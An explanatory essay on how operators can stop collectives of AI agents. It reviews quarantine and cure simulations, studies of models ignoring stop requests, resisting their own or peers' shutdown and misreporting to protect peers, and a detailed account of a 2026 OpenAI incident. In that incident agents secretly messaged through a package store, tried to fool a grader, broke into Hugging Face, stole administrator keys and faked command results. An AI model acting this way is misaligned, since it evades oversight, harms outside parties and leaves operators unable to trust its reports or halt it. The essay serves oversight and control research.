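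Targeting the best-connected agents should reduce the number that need to be isolated, but it may still not be enough. Wong and Tai (2026), in *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on Complex Networks*, simulated a computer virus on a network with hubs. At each step, an infected computer had a 15% chance of infecting each neighbour and a 3% chance of recovering, after which it could catch the virus again. About 95% of the computers ended up infected. Isolating the best-connected 1% or 2% from the start did almost nothing, and isolating 3% delayed the outbreak. With 5% isolated, infection levelled off at 60% to 70% of computers.

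At those rates, an infected computer has about an 85% chance of infecting a given neighbour before it recovers, so the virus crosses most of the links that quarantine leaves open. Wong and Tai also simulated a well-maintained network with antivirus software, where the chance of infection was 3% per step and the chance of recovery 8%. This reduces the chance of infecting a neighbour to about 28%, and infection levelled off at 20% to 30% without any quarantine. Quarantining a few hubs probably works best alongside measures that make every agent harder to affect and quicker to recover.

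### Cures that spread

An operator who controls only a few agents can't isolate or reset the others, but might be able to introduce a fix that spreads from agent to agent. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 128 simulated agents that could interpret images. In each round, the agents formed random pairs. One agent in each pair chose an image from its collection and asked the other about it, and the other kept a copy. An attacker had given one agent an altered image that agents were especially likely to choose and that made them produce harmful text.

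If r is the share of infected agents, β the chance that an infected agent infects the partner it questions, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a round, then r changes at the rate

βr(1 − r)/2 − γr

The factor of ½ is there because only half the agents ask questions in any round. The infection dies out if β is less than 2γ. Otherwise, the infected share of agents levels off at 1 − 2γ/β. For example, it levels off at 75% when β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1.

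Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave four of the 128 agents a program that checked conversations for harmful output. When the program found any, it made a harmless image that agents were even more likely to choose than the attacker's. This image then spread as a cure, in the same way as the infection. Their analysis shows that the infection disappears in the long run if the cure converts infected agents faster than the infection converts cured ones.

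The cure lowered peak infection from at least 99% of agents to between 55% and 78%, and no more than about 3% were still infected by round 50. The checking program was not especially accurate, but the agents running it usually encountered the harmful image several times, so they had several chances to catch it. When the attacker used the cure to design a new infection, the second outbreak was smaller than the first.

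About 90% of the agents had been infected at some point, so the cure came too late for most of them. A high recovery rate helps little if an infected agent can do irreversible damage in one round. Using 16 curing agents instead of four lowered the peak infection rate to about 40%.

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, object that such a cure suppresses the harmful image without restoring the agents to normal. Cured agents keep choosing the cure, so they all discuss much the same thing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the variety of images that agents chose under Cowpox averaged 69% to 78% of the normal level.

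The proposed alternative is for every agent to check itself before talking to others. The agent simulates conversations between several made-up characters, who choose different images if the agent is healthy but keep choosing the same one if it is infected. When both the images and the text vary too little, the agent either deletes its most recent image or searches for the harmful one by repeatedly halving its collection and testing each half.

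| | No defence | Cowpox | Self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running the defence | None | 4 of 128 | All 128 |
| Agents ever infected | 100% in most tests | About 90%, and nearly 100% in most tests by Ma and colleagues | At most 5.5% |
| Variety of images chosen, compared with normal | 62–65% | 69–78% | 100% |

Self-checking stops the infection much earlier, but it roughly doubles the running time. Every agent also has to take part, so it can't protect a group in which most agents belong to someone else. It wrongly flags about 7% of healthy agents, so with four infected agents among 128, a single round of checks would flag eight or nine healthy ones. The clean-up removed 98% of harmful images but also deleted about a fifth of the harmless ones.

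Both defences rely on the infection in this attack being a single image that agents choose repeatedly. A program can recognise the image by that repetition or outcompete it with another image. Agents that take up an unsafe plan may each pursue it differently, and a check for repetition would then miss them. A cure for a plan would have to be something like a persuasive message that the project is over, and agents would have to pass it on more readily than the plan.

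The operator may also need to stop a spreading cure. In a test on single answers, Cowpox's checking program wrongly flagged 2.8% as harmful. Wu, Zhang and colleagues expect few such mistakes because so few agents run the program, but a cure made by mistake would spread just as well as a correct one.

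## Whether AI agents obey a stop that reaches them

Operators don't have to hunt down agents that stop when asked. But a stop request can fail at any of four points:

- *Receiving:* the request has to enter the text that the model reads before choosing its next action.
- *Noticing:* the model has to pick the request out from everything else in that text.
- *Understanding:* the model has to recognise that the request applies to what it is doing now.
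- *Obeying:* the agent has to take no further action on the task.

Sending the request over several channels helps if an agent missed it, but not if the agent read it, understood it and kept working.

### How an agent decides that it has finished

Agents already need a way to stop when their tasks end. After each reply from the model, the program that runs the agent has to decide whether to request another. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examines how 17 widely used frameworks for building agents make this decision.

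In 13 of the 17 frameworks, when a normal run ends depends on something the model produces. Some look for an agreed phrase in the reply, and some give the model a special tool for ending the task. Others, including toolkits from OpenAI and Anthropic, end the run when a reply contains no request to use a tool. Three frameworks use other rules, such as a condition on the recorded state of the task or a limit on the number of rounds. The remaining framework's documentation doesn't explain how a normal run ends. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage and not at random, so the count shows that the practice is common but not exactly how common.

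In many of these frameworks, an agent can obey a stop request by replying without using a tool. But the program can't tell whether such a reply means the agent is obeying, has finished its task, or is only making a passing remark. OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, has a separate status for stuck agents but records a text reply without a tool request as a finished task, so an operator can't tell from that record whether the work is done.

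The model's own account of its progress is not a safe substitute. Wang and colleagues told models to label each message to a simulated customer with the current stage of the task, and compared the labels with the true state of the simulation:

| Model | Correct labels while work was under way | Correct labels after the task was complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 87% |
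| Claude Opus 5 | 95% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra ignore a formatting error in its replies. The two older models usually reported a stage they had already passed. The two newer ones were accurate during the work but often labelled a completed task as unfinished. They may have been cautious, since many of these errors came before the customer had confirmed that the problem was solved. The errors are still a problem for anyone trying to stop an agent, because a model that treats its task as unfinished may have a reason to continue.

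Handing work over can cause the opposite error, in which a model reports unfinished work as complete. When researchers withdrew a tool that a model needed and assigned the remaining step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6% to 64% across nine models. Agents in a group often hand steps to each other, so one could report a project as complete while another is still working on it.

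### Requests to stop in the middle of a task

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested what happens when an agent is asked to halt partway through a task. The agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a notice telling it to issue no further commands and report back. The notice appeared either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

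| How the request arrived | Agents that mentioned it in their final message | Agents that stopped |
|---|---|---|
| In the output of a command | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| As a message in the conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In 20 control runs without a request, every agent completed the check. The agents that received a request behaved similarly, running about two and a half more commands on average. No agent stopped in the 40 runs with a request. The true rate of stopping could still be as high as about 9%, but it is clearly low for these models on this task.

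Developers partly want agents to ignore a notice in a command's output, because an attacker can put text there too and could easily hijack an agent that obeyed every instruction it found. That reason doesn't apply to the agents that received the request in the conversation. All of them acknowledged it, but they tended to finish the check and write the summary before mentioning that someone had asked them to stop. Munirathinam notes that they may have been wrapping up, since only a few harmless commands remained. Running two more commands would matter much more if the task were deleting files.

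In the same set-up, by contrast, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the request was in the command output. It mentioned the request in 19, so in at least three runs it noticed the request and carried on. It completed all ten control runs, so a general tendency to finish early doesn't explain the stops. GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none of 20 runs.

These models are old. Both OpenAI models came out in 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came out in 2025. Munirathinam also ran a simulated task with six models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5. When the models were only asked to stop, they did so in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs, but no other model stopped in more than 5 of 20. Poor compliance is therefore not limited to models from 2024, but these tests don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

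A model's response to one kind of request also doesn't reliably predict its response to another. When a server's login notice asked agents not to start work at all, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 11, but Gemini was the more likely of the two to stop when asked in the middle of a task. An operator therefore has to test the actual request at the point in the work where it would arrive.

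If 1,000 agents receive a request to stop and 80% of them obey, the same rate as Gemini, 200 carry on. If each repeated request had the same success rate, a second would leave 40 running and a third would leave eight. But the agents that ignored the first request are probably the least likely to obey the next, so repetition may achieve much less.

Munirathinam's alternative was a small program that scanned the results of every tool the agent used and ended the run as soon as it found the halt notice. As one would expect from a fixed rule, it worked in all 120 runs with a notice and never triggered in the 60 runs without one. This method doesn't depend on the model complying, but the operator has to control the program that runs the agent. Anyone who can insert the notice can also halt the agent, unless the scanner checks for a signature.

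### Why a model might keep working

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. How often they interfered depended heavily on the model and on how clearly the instructions told it to allow shutdown. Surprisingly, models obeyed that instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where operators put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

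A reader commenting on the forum post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* offered the plausible explanation that developers train these models on many automatically graded tasks, and the models go on acting as if a hidden grader will score whether they finish. This would also fit the behavior of the agents that completed the server check before mentioning the halt. If this is right, the cause is a habit of finishing tasks, which might change if training rewarded stopping on request.

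### When another model would be shut down

In a collective, an agent may also have to help stop other agents. Potter and colleagues tested whether models would do this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They gave a model a routine job at a fictional company, such as grading a second model's work. If the first model did the job faithfully, the company would shut down the second, and nobody asked the first model to prevent the shutdown.

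The model also had a record of past games with its peer. The record described the peer as cooperative (a trust score of 9.5 out of 10), mixed (5.2) or uncooperative (2.1). Some scenarios tested whether the model reported honestly, and others tested whether it interfered with the shutdown process.

All eight models disobeyed their instructions to protect a peer AI model in at least some scenarios. They did this even for uncooperative peers, though more often for cooperative ones. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash protected a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials in one scenario, and that Gemini 3 Pro did so in up to 97% in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical. Open refusal still obstructs the operator, but it lets the operator know that the model isn't complying.

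The presence of a peer also made models more likely to resist their own shutdown. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found the same effect in a separate experiment that had models evaluate themselves with and without information about a peer:

| Model | Experiment | Resisted its own shutdown, no peer | Resisted its own shutdown, peer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Potter and colleagues | 1% | 31% |
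| GPT-4o | Yang | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yang | 2% | 83% |

A developer who tested these models on their own would have concluded that they almost never resist. But the effect isn't universal. Yang tested four models and found three patterns: overriding the shutdown, refusing to take part, and complying fully.

In *Peer preservation in LLMs*, other researchers repeated part of the work by Potter and colleagues with five models. They confirmed that models protect peers and generally protect cooperative ones more, but they did not closely reproduce all the original rates. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they ran Gemini 3 Flash again, perhaps because Google had changed the service. The most striking figure, 99.7%, came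 from Gemini 3 Flash, whose results were the hardest to reproduce. More reasoning made peer protection more common in Gemini 3 Flash and less common in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

### Is it only an act?

One objection is that the models were role-playing. The scenarios resemble fiction about AI, which is in the models' training data, and a record of 47 rounds of trust games strongly suggests to them that the relationship matters. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind had reported in March 2026 that earlier cases of models scheming to save themselves stemmed largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the goal, and that the behaviour almost disappeared without such wording.

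Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such wording. The paper lists several possible causes: role-play, imitation of training data, an overly broad idea of harm, and a genuine motive to preserve peers. Song says the practical consequences are the same whatever the cause. She is right that a false report misleads an operator even if the model is only playing a role. But the cause affects how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary work, where the cues may be missing.

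The original prompts were not entirely neutral either, since they told models to keep working until no actions remained and that they needed no permission to complete the task. A follow-up by the same group, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, therefore includes a version without these instructions. Other versions use the names of real AI companies, replace the games with ordinary conversation, or pair the model with a peer from another developer. One replaces the peer's files with a large customer database to check whether models save anything that looks valuable. Another explicitly tells the model to follow the rules. The group concludes that models protect peers in defiance of users' instructions.

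The follow-up also reproduced the behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two programs that developers use for real work. Even there, the agents discovered in 16 cases that an important file was fake. The group saw no major change in what the agents did, but it is hard to study a model this way if it can detect a test.

The replication weakens a popular interpretation that AI models are loyal to their own kind. When the researchers replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job, models protected the human about as much. The behaviour looks more like a general reluctance to harm a colleague. Either way, an operator who wants to end a collective has the same problem. Fortune (2026) reports the researchers' warning that agents may become reluctant to recommend shutdowns or report failures. It is safer to have ordinary code carry out a shutdown and to check an agent's assessment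 of its peers against other evidence.

### How learners come to avoid interruptions

A system can also learn to avoid being stopped without any concept of shutdown. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that bring the most reward. If interruptions reduce its reward, it may learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. This avoidance comes from the learning process, whereas the shutdown problem concerns what an agent with a given goal has reason to do.

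*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The cars are rewarded for speed and penalized slightly for driving too close together. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, because the penalty is smaller than the reward it would lose by slowing down. Adam can still brake, but he is now afraid to. Bob's car learned this behavior entirely from interruptions to Adam's car, since nobody ever interrupted Bob's.

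The paper calls a group of learners dynamically safely interruptible if it meets two conditions:

1. The agents keep trying every action in every situation, even as the probability that they respond to an interruption approaches 100%.
2. Given the agents' current estimates, the situation and the action taken, what an agent learns from a step doesn't depend on how likely interruptions are.

Whether a group can meet the second condition depends on what its members see. Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if they match. B currently prefers 1 but picks at random a fraction ε of the time. An operator also tries to interrupt B at every step, succeeding with probability θ, and an interruption forces B to choose 1. When A chooses 0, its chance of earning a point is

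(ε/2)(1 − θ)

With ε = 0.2, that is 10% without interruptions and 1% when θ is 0.9.

If A is an *independent learner*, it sees only its own action and reward. It then learns to rate choosing 0 lower than it otherwise would, because it can't tell that an operator was controlling B. El Mhamdi and colleagues use this game to prove that independent learners can fail the second condition.

A *joint-action learner* sees what every agent did and keeps a separate estimate for each combination of actions. The reward for "A took action 0, B took action 1" is zero whether B chose its action or an interruption forced it, so interruptions don't distort the estimate. The paper proves that joint-action learners meet both conditions if they explore enough and use a suitable learning rule. One such rule is Q-learning, which values the next situation by the best action available there. A rule that uses the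 action the agent actually takes next can fail, because an interruption may have changed that action.

The paper proves that independent learners can be made to meet both conditions too, if a signal tells every agent when an operator has interrupted any of them and they all discard what they observed in that step. The share of experience lost rises steeply with the size of the group, because interrupting one agent makes them all discard the step. If operators interrupt each agent in 1% of steps, independently of the others, 1,000 agents can keep almost none of their experience.

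Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only what agents learn from each step. Interruptions can still make some situations more common, and so push a group towards one stable pattern of behaviour when several are possible.

### What doesn't carry over to language models

Several assumptions behind these proofs fail for AI agents that run language models:

- The learners keep a table with a separate value for each situation and action. In a neural network, a change made for one situation affects many others, and El Mhamdi and colleagues left networks to later work.
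- Every agent sees the full state of its surroundings and returns to each situation again and again. An AI agent sees only the text in front of it and may never meet the same situation twice.
- The theory is meant for agents that don't communicate. An AI agent can tell thousands of others how operators stop them, and discarding its experience from training doesn't remove a note that it left on a shared board.
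- The learners know about interruptions only from experience. A language model has read about shutdowns before anyone tries to stop it.
- An interruption replaces the agent's action, whatever the agent would have chosen. A stop request leaves the choice to the model.

The car example is still a useful warning for anyone who trains agents together. If a run that ends on request scores lower than a completed one, training favours agents that finish the task before stopping, and possibly agents whose partners are hard to interrupt. Developers could leave interrupted runs out of the scoring, so that stopping is neither rewarded nor penalised. Plans such as OpenAI's would go further by training agents to stop safely, but too large a reward for stopping would bring back the problem of agents that provoke their own shutdown.

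## How a group of OpenAI agents formed, re-formed and ended in 2026

In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training began leaving one another messages, although the company had meant to keep them apart. By mid-July, about 1,200 agents belonged to a collective that nobody had planned. It survived losing many members and its access to outside systems, and ended only after OpenAI shut down the agents, their message board and finally the models. Most of the evidence comes from two accounts published on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and a joint investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI.

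### Notes in a package store

The agents worked in separate sandboxes, many without internet access. But they all fetched software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted, and they could also write to it. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note there asking others to upload it. From the next day onwards, other agents found notes there and added their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they could do this without breaking in.

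An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the store. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and replaced it with an empty one on 6 July.

Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes the clearing of the board as an attempt to curb the messaging, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that clearing the board was a side effect of rebuilding the store. The leaders handling the outage had not understood that the board existed or why it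 mattered. They were repairing a security flaw, so they had little reason to check whether the agents would start communicating again.

### The second board

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. In one of them, ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days.

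On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and asked for help by creating a folder in the store with its message as the folder's name. It apparently didn't know that other agents had started a smaller board a few hours earlier. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

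The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without using the flaws. They could have submitted these codes and passed, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject codes obtained this way. Agents with different tasks therefore began working together to fool the scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its internal systems, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

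### Coordinators without a chief

About ten hours after the board began, PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. METR calls this agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI withheld part of its name. PHASEONE[big] gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, with its share falling from roughly a fifth on 9 July to a twentieth by 11 July. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

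Most agents seem to have had their own reasons for joining the attack. The investigators had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 had an interest in the scorer and only 25 had an assignment from another agent. The investigators did not check these results in detail. If they are roughly right, silencing the coordinators would have left most members with a reason to continue.

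The collective could also benefit when a member's run ended. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. Several of these agents crashed or ended their own runs, and the rest of the collective kept what they had learned.

### HOLD, VETO and STOP

Because the agents shared files and servers, they often got in each other's way. To deal with this, they developed a small vocabulary. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal, STOP to call off an activity and GO to allow one to proceed.

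These conventions sometimes worked well. In one team, only agent B was supposed to write to a shared storage area. When B's file vanished and B stopped replying, agent D had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule. D looked up what another agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D and did not write anything itself.

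In another case, an agent asked the board to approve or veto an email to the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Both were using a computer that agents had broken into, and the campaign continued without that tactic. Agents also obeyed a HOLD from JAN183411, a coordinator of the attack, while it prepared the next step.

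The conventions failed when an agent was in a hurry or didn't comply. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes of a risky proposal, received none and went ahead. Another complained that a peer's programs were blocking a shared queue and that the peer had ignored requests to pause. A third noticed that many agents were violating a hold, which it continued to respect.

Agents that treated the board as an authority also used its signals, or the absence of them, to justify going further. One agent had paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. A different agent reasoned that it was free to try some cloud credentials because no HOLD covered them.

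On 9 July, an agent tried to force its own sandbox to restart and never reported back. The others concluded that its run had ended for good and warned everyone not to repeat the test. METR found that agents were much more cautious about such tests afterwards. The warning suppressed one dangerous activity while other work continued, much as a honeybee's stop signal does after a hornet attack. METR describes no signals in which agents called for the collective itself to end.

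Agents that objected to the whole effort mostly left. Their departure had little visible effect on the others. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it hadn't intended. Anyone could post under any name, so agents began to sign important messages with digital keys. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages in total. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had any right to give orders. Still, after that morning, it would have been harder for an operator to mislead the group by faking a STOP from a trusted coordinator.

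### One ending after another

| Date in July | What ended | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | The first store and its message board | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board by 8 July |
| 12 | Many agents' runs, including those of the 11 leading coordinators of the attack | The remaining agents kept using the board and attacking Hugging Face |
| 13 | Access to Hugging Face | Agents turned to OpenAI's own systems |
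| 19–20 | The ExploitGym runs and 311 repositories that agents used for messages | Other work with the same family of models |
| 23–25 | All known work with that family, then all training and use of the main model | One little-used version of the model |
| 29 | That version | Neither account describes any later activity |

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. Nobody has explained this publicly. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed the runs, because two batches that had started at different times stopped together and no agent had mentioned a shared deadline. They did not examine how the individual runs ended.

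Whatever the cause, the effect was close to removing a network's hubs at once. Activity fell sharply, but the attack continued. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents collected more Hugging Face credentials that afternoon and copied source code shortly after midnight. By 13 July, an agent called CDA23 had become an important coordinator. It is impossible to tell from this episode how much the coordinators mattered, because many ordinary members disappeared with them and the attack had also failed to find anything useful about the scorer.

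Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off access. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the last recorded action to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The cutoff worked whether or not the agents agreed to it or understood what had happened. One took the error message for an overloaded server and decided to wait. Another posted to the board that its credential no longer worked and that this line of work was over, which helped spread the news that further attempts were pointless. The cutoff contained the collective but didn't stop it. Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's package store the same day and went further into OpenAI's systems over the following week.

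Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents took control of more research machines and created a new administrator account. Early on 20 July, responders disabled the 311 repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI also blocked new launches of the test and later removed the package store from that research environment. On 6 July, by contrast, it had replaced the store and then launched thousands of new agents. The stop probably lasted this time because OpenAI dealt with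 the running agents, their successors, the board and the access the agents had gained.

Even so, the count was incomplete. Staff reported on 23 July that all work with the model family had been shut down, but six days later OpenAI found another version still in use. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this version was doing harm. Still, a check that can find versions in use is better evidence of a complete shutdown than a report that everything is off.

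Neither account mentions anyone asking the agents to stop. The incident therefore says little about whether they would have obeyed their operator.

### What outlasted the agents

Three things carried over from one group of agents to the next, and each needed a different remedy.

The most visible were traces, the messages and several thousand files that stayed on the board after their authors had stopped running. METR found that a later wave of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted the practice of signing messages. This is stigmergy, in which agents coordinate through traces left in a shared environment, as ants do with scent and these agents did with text. An operator can delete traces or block access to them, as OpenAI did on 20 July.

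Training may be one reason that deleting the first board did not prevent the second. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI began training a highly persistent new model on 11 June, and that it could benefit from messages left by earlier models. This research model was behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication was fairly steady, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a by-product of teaching models to work together through an approved tool, and that training then reinforced it.

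It is hard to say how much the training mattered. The agents on 8 July, like those in May, also faced impossible tasks and had a shared store they could write to. PHASEONE10841 seems to have worked out for itself that folder names could carry messages, and a model without the training might have done the same more slowly. If the training was responsible, an empty store could never have been enough to stop the behaviour, because every new copy of the model would start with the habit. OpenAI would have to retrain the model or stop using it.

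The third thing was leftover credentials. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package store used to approve administrators and left a copy in the store, along with code for using it. On 19 July, agents running a different model found both and regained administrator access. This could happen even if the original agents were no longer running. Deleting the copy in the store would not have been a reliable fix, since agents had also sent the key to an outside site, and only replacing the key makes every copy useless.

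### How far the evidence goes

Three people carried out the METR and Redwood investigation, spending six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on AI agents to read them. These reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators caught the reading agents making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and could not rule out deliberate deception.

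The investigators estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. About 7% of the transcripts contain command results that agents faked. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's response and everything after 13 July, so the public account of the final shutdown is OpenAI's own, although it hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings. OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

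### A prompt loop or a step towards takeover

Newport argues that the agents were simple programs running in a loop, not a secret civilization, and that a long chain of steps suggested by a language model will naturally drift from what anyone intended. Newport first explained the swarm as a main program splitting up its work, then corrected this on 1 September, after METR found that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent programs. Newport also warns against simply trusting the agents' quoted reasoning, because a model's stated reasoning may not match how it reached its answer, and stories about rogue AI in its training data may influence what it writes. Newport recommends stopping such experiments and holding companies liable for the damage.

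Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, writing that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra expected the most advanced agents to be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company within about another six months. Such a group could draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed over more and more of its work.

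Newport is right that written reasoning is weak evidence of motive, and this casts some doubt on the count of agents' reasons for joining the attack. It doesn't affect the record of what they did, including the handovers, the assignments and the holds they obeyed. Talking about agents' goals can also be useful without claiming that they are conscious. A reader replied to Newport that people can use such talk to make predictions, for example that the agents would have skipped much of this activity if they had not expected the scorer to check their methods.

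Newport's description is more reassuring about stopping the agents. OpenAI could end each program from outside, whatever the model wrote, and neither account describes agents resisting attempts to end their runs. Cotra's scenario instead starts with operators who may not know what is running. The July evidence is stronger for this weakness than for resistance. The second board operated for 11 days before OpenAI acted, although its agents rarely showed any interest in hiding from people. Cotra's timetable and the later steps from a hidden group to a takeover go well beyond what the incident can establish.

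### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Its graders now also give more credit to a model that recognises a broken task, asks for clarification or stops safely. This change addresses the impossible tasks that led most agents to use the board.

OpenAI is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions, such as the GO that overcame an agent's doubts. This could make them distrust vetoes too, since the veto of the email was also unauthorised. It would be safer if agents were more suspicious of peers who urge them to act than of peers who ask them to hold back.

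On 27 June, staff let a suspicious run continue by default. OpenAI's new incident-response rules reverse that default. Automated monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building tools to halt every run of a given agent or test across the company, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. It eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases. Its revised plan is also meant to settle who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

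OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, since OpenAI had improved the monitors by studying this incident. The delay of up to an hour is much shorter than the five and a half hours of 19 July, but it is still long for agents that posted more than a thousand messages on a new board in three hours.

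## Stopping agents through what they all depend on

OpenAI could end the July collective because it controlled the agents, the machines they ran on, the model behind most of them and the store where they left messages. If a thousand different people had owned those agents, no single owner could have halted them all. The agents might still have had a shared dependency, something outside the collective that they all needed, such as computing power, a model provider or credentials. A company that supplies a shared dependency can stop agents it doesn't own by withdrawing it, whether or not the agents cooperate.

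OpenClaw is a free program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. People install it on their own computers or rented servers, give it access to data such as their email and files, and send it instructions through a chat app. No company runs all the OpenClaw agents, but the program doesn't include a language model. Each owner has to connect it to one, and many choose a commercial model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Agents in different countries may therefore rely on the same company's model to choose their actions. If the company stops answering their requests, they can't choose their next action, although programs they have already started will keep running.

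Suppose 1,000 OpenClaw agents are working on a project that needs at least 300 of them. Five hundred use a model from provider A, 300 use one from provider B, and 200 run a model on their owners' hardware. If A cuts off its 500, the project continues with the other 500. If B also cuts off its 300, only 200 are left and the project stops. But it can resume as soon as 100 of the 800 agents that lost their model get access to another. A shared dependency is therefore useful for stopping a collective only if enough members need it and few can replace it quickly.

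### Who can withdraw what

| Dependency | Who can withdraw it | How quickly | What else stops | How agents could do without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The machine's owner or a cloud company | Seconds to minutes, once someone has found the machine | Other work on the same machine | Move to another machine |
| Model provider | The company that runs the model | Minutes to hours | Other work by the same accounts, or by every customer if the company withdraws the model | Use another provider or a downloaded model |
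| Credentials | The service that issued them | Often at once, sometimes after an hour or so | Other programs that share the login | Steal or create new ones |
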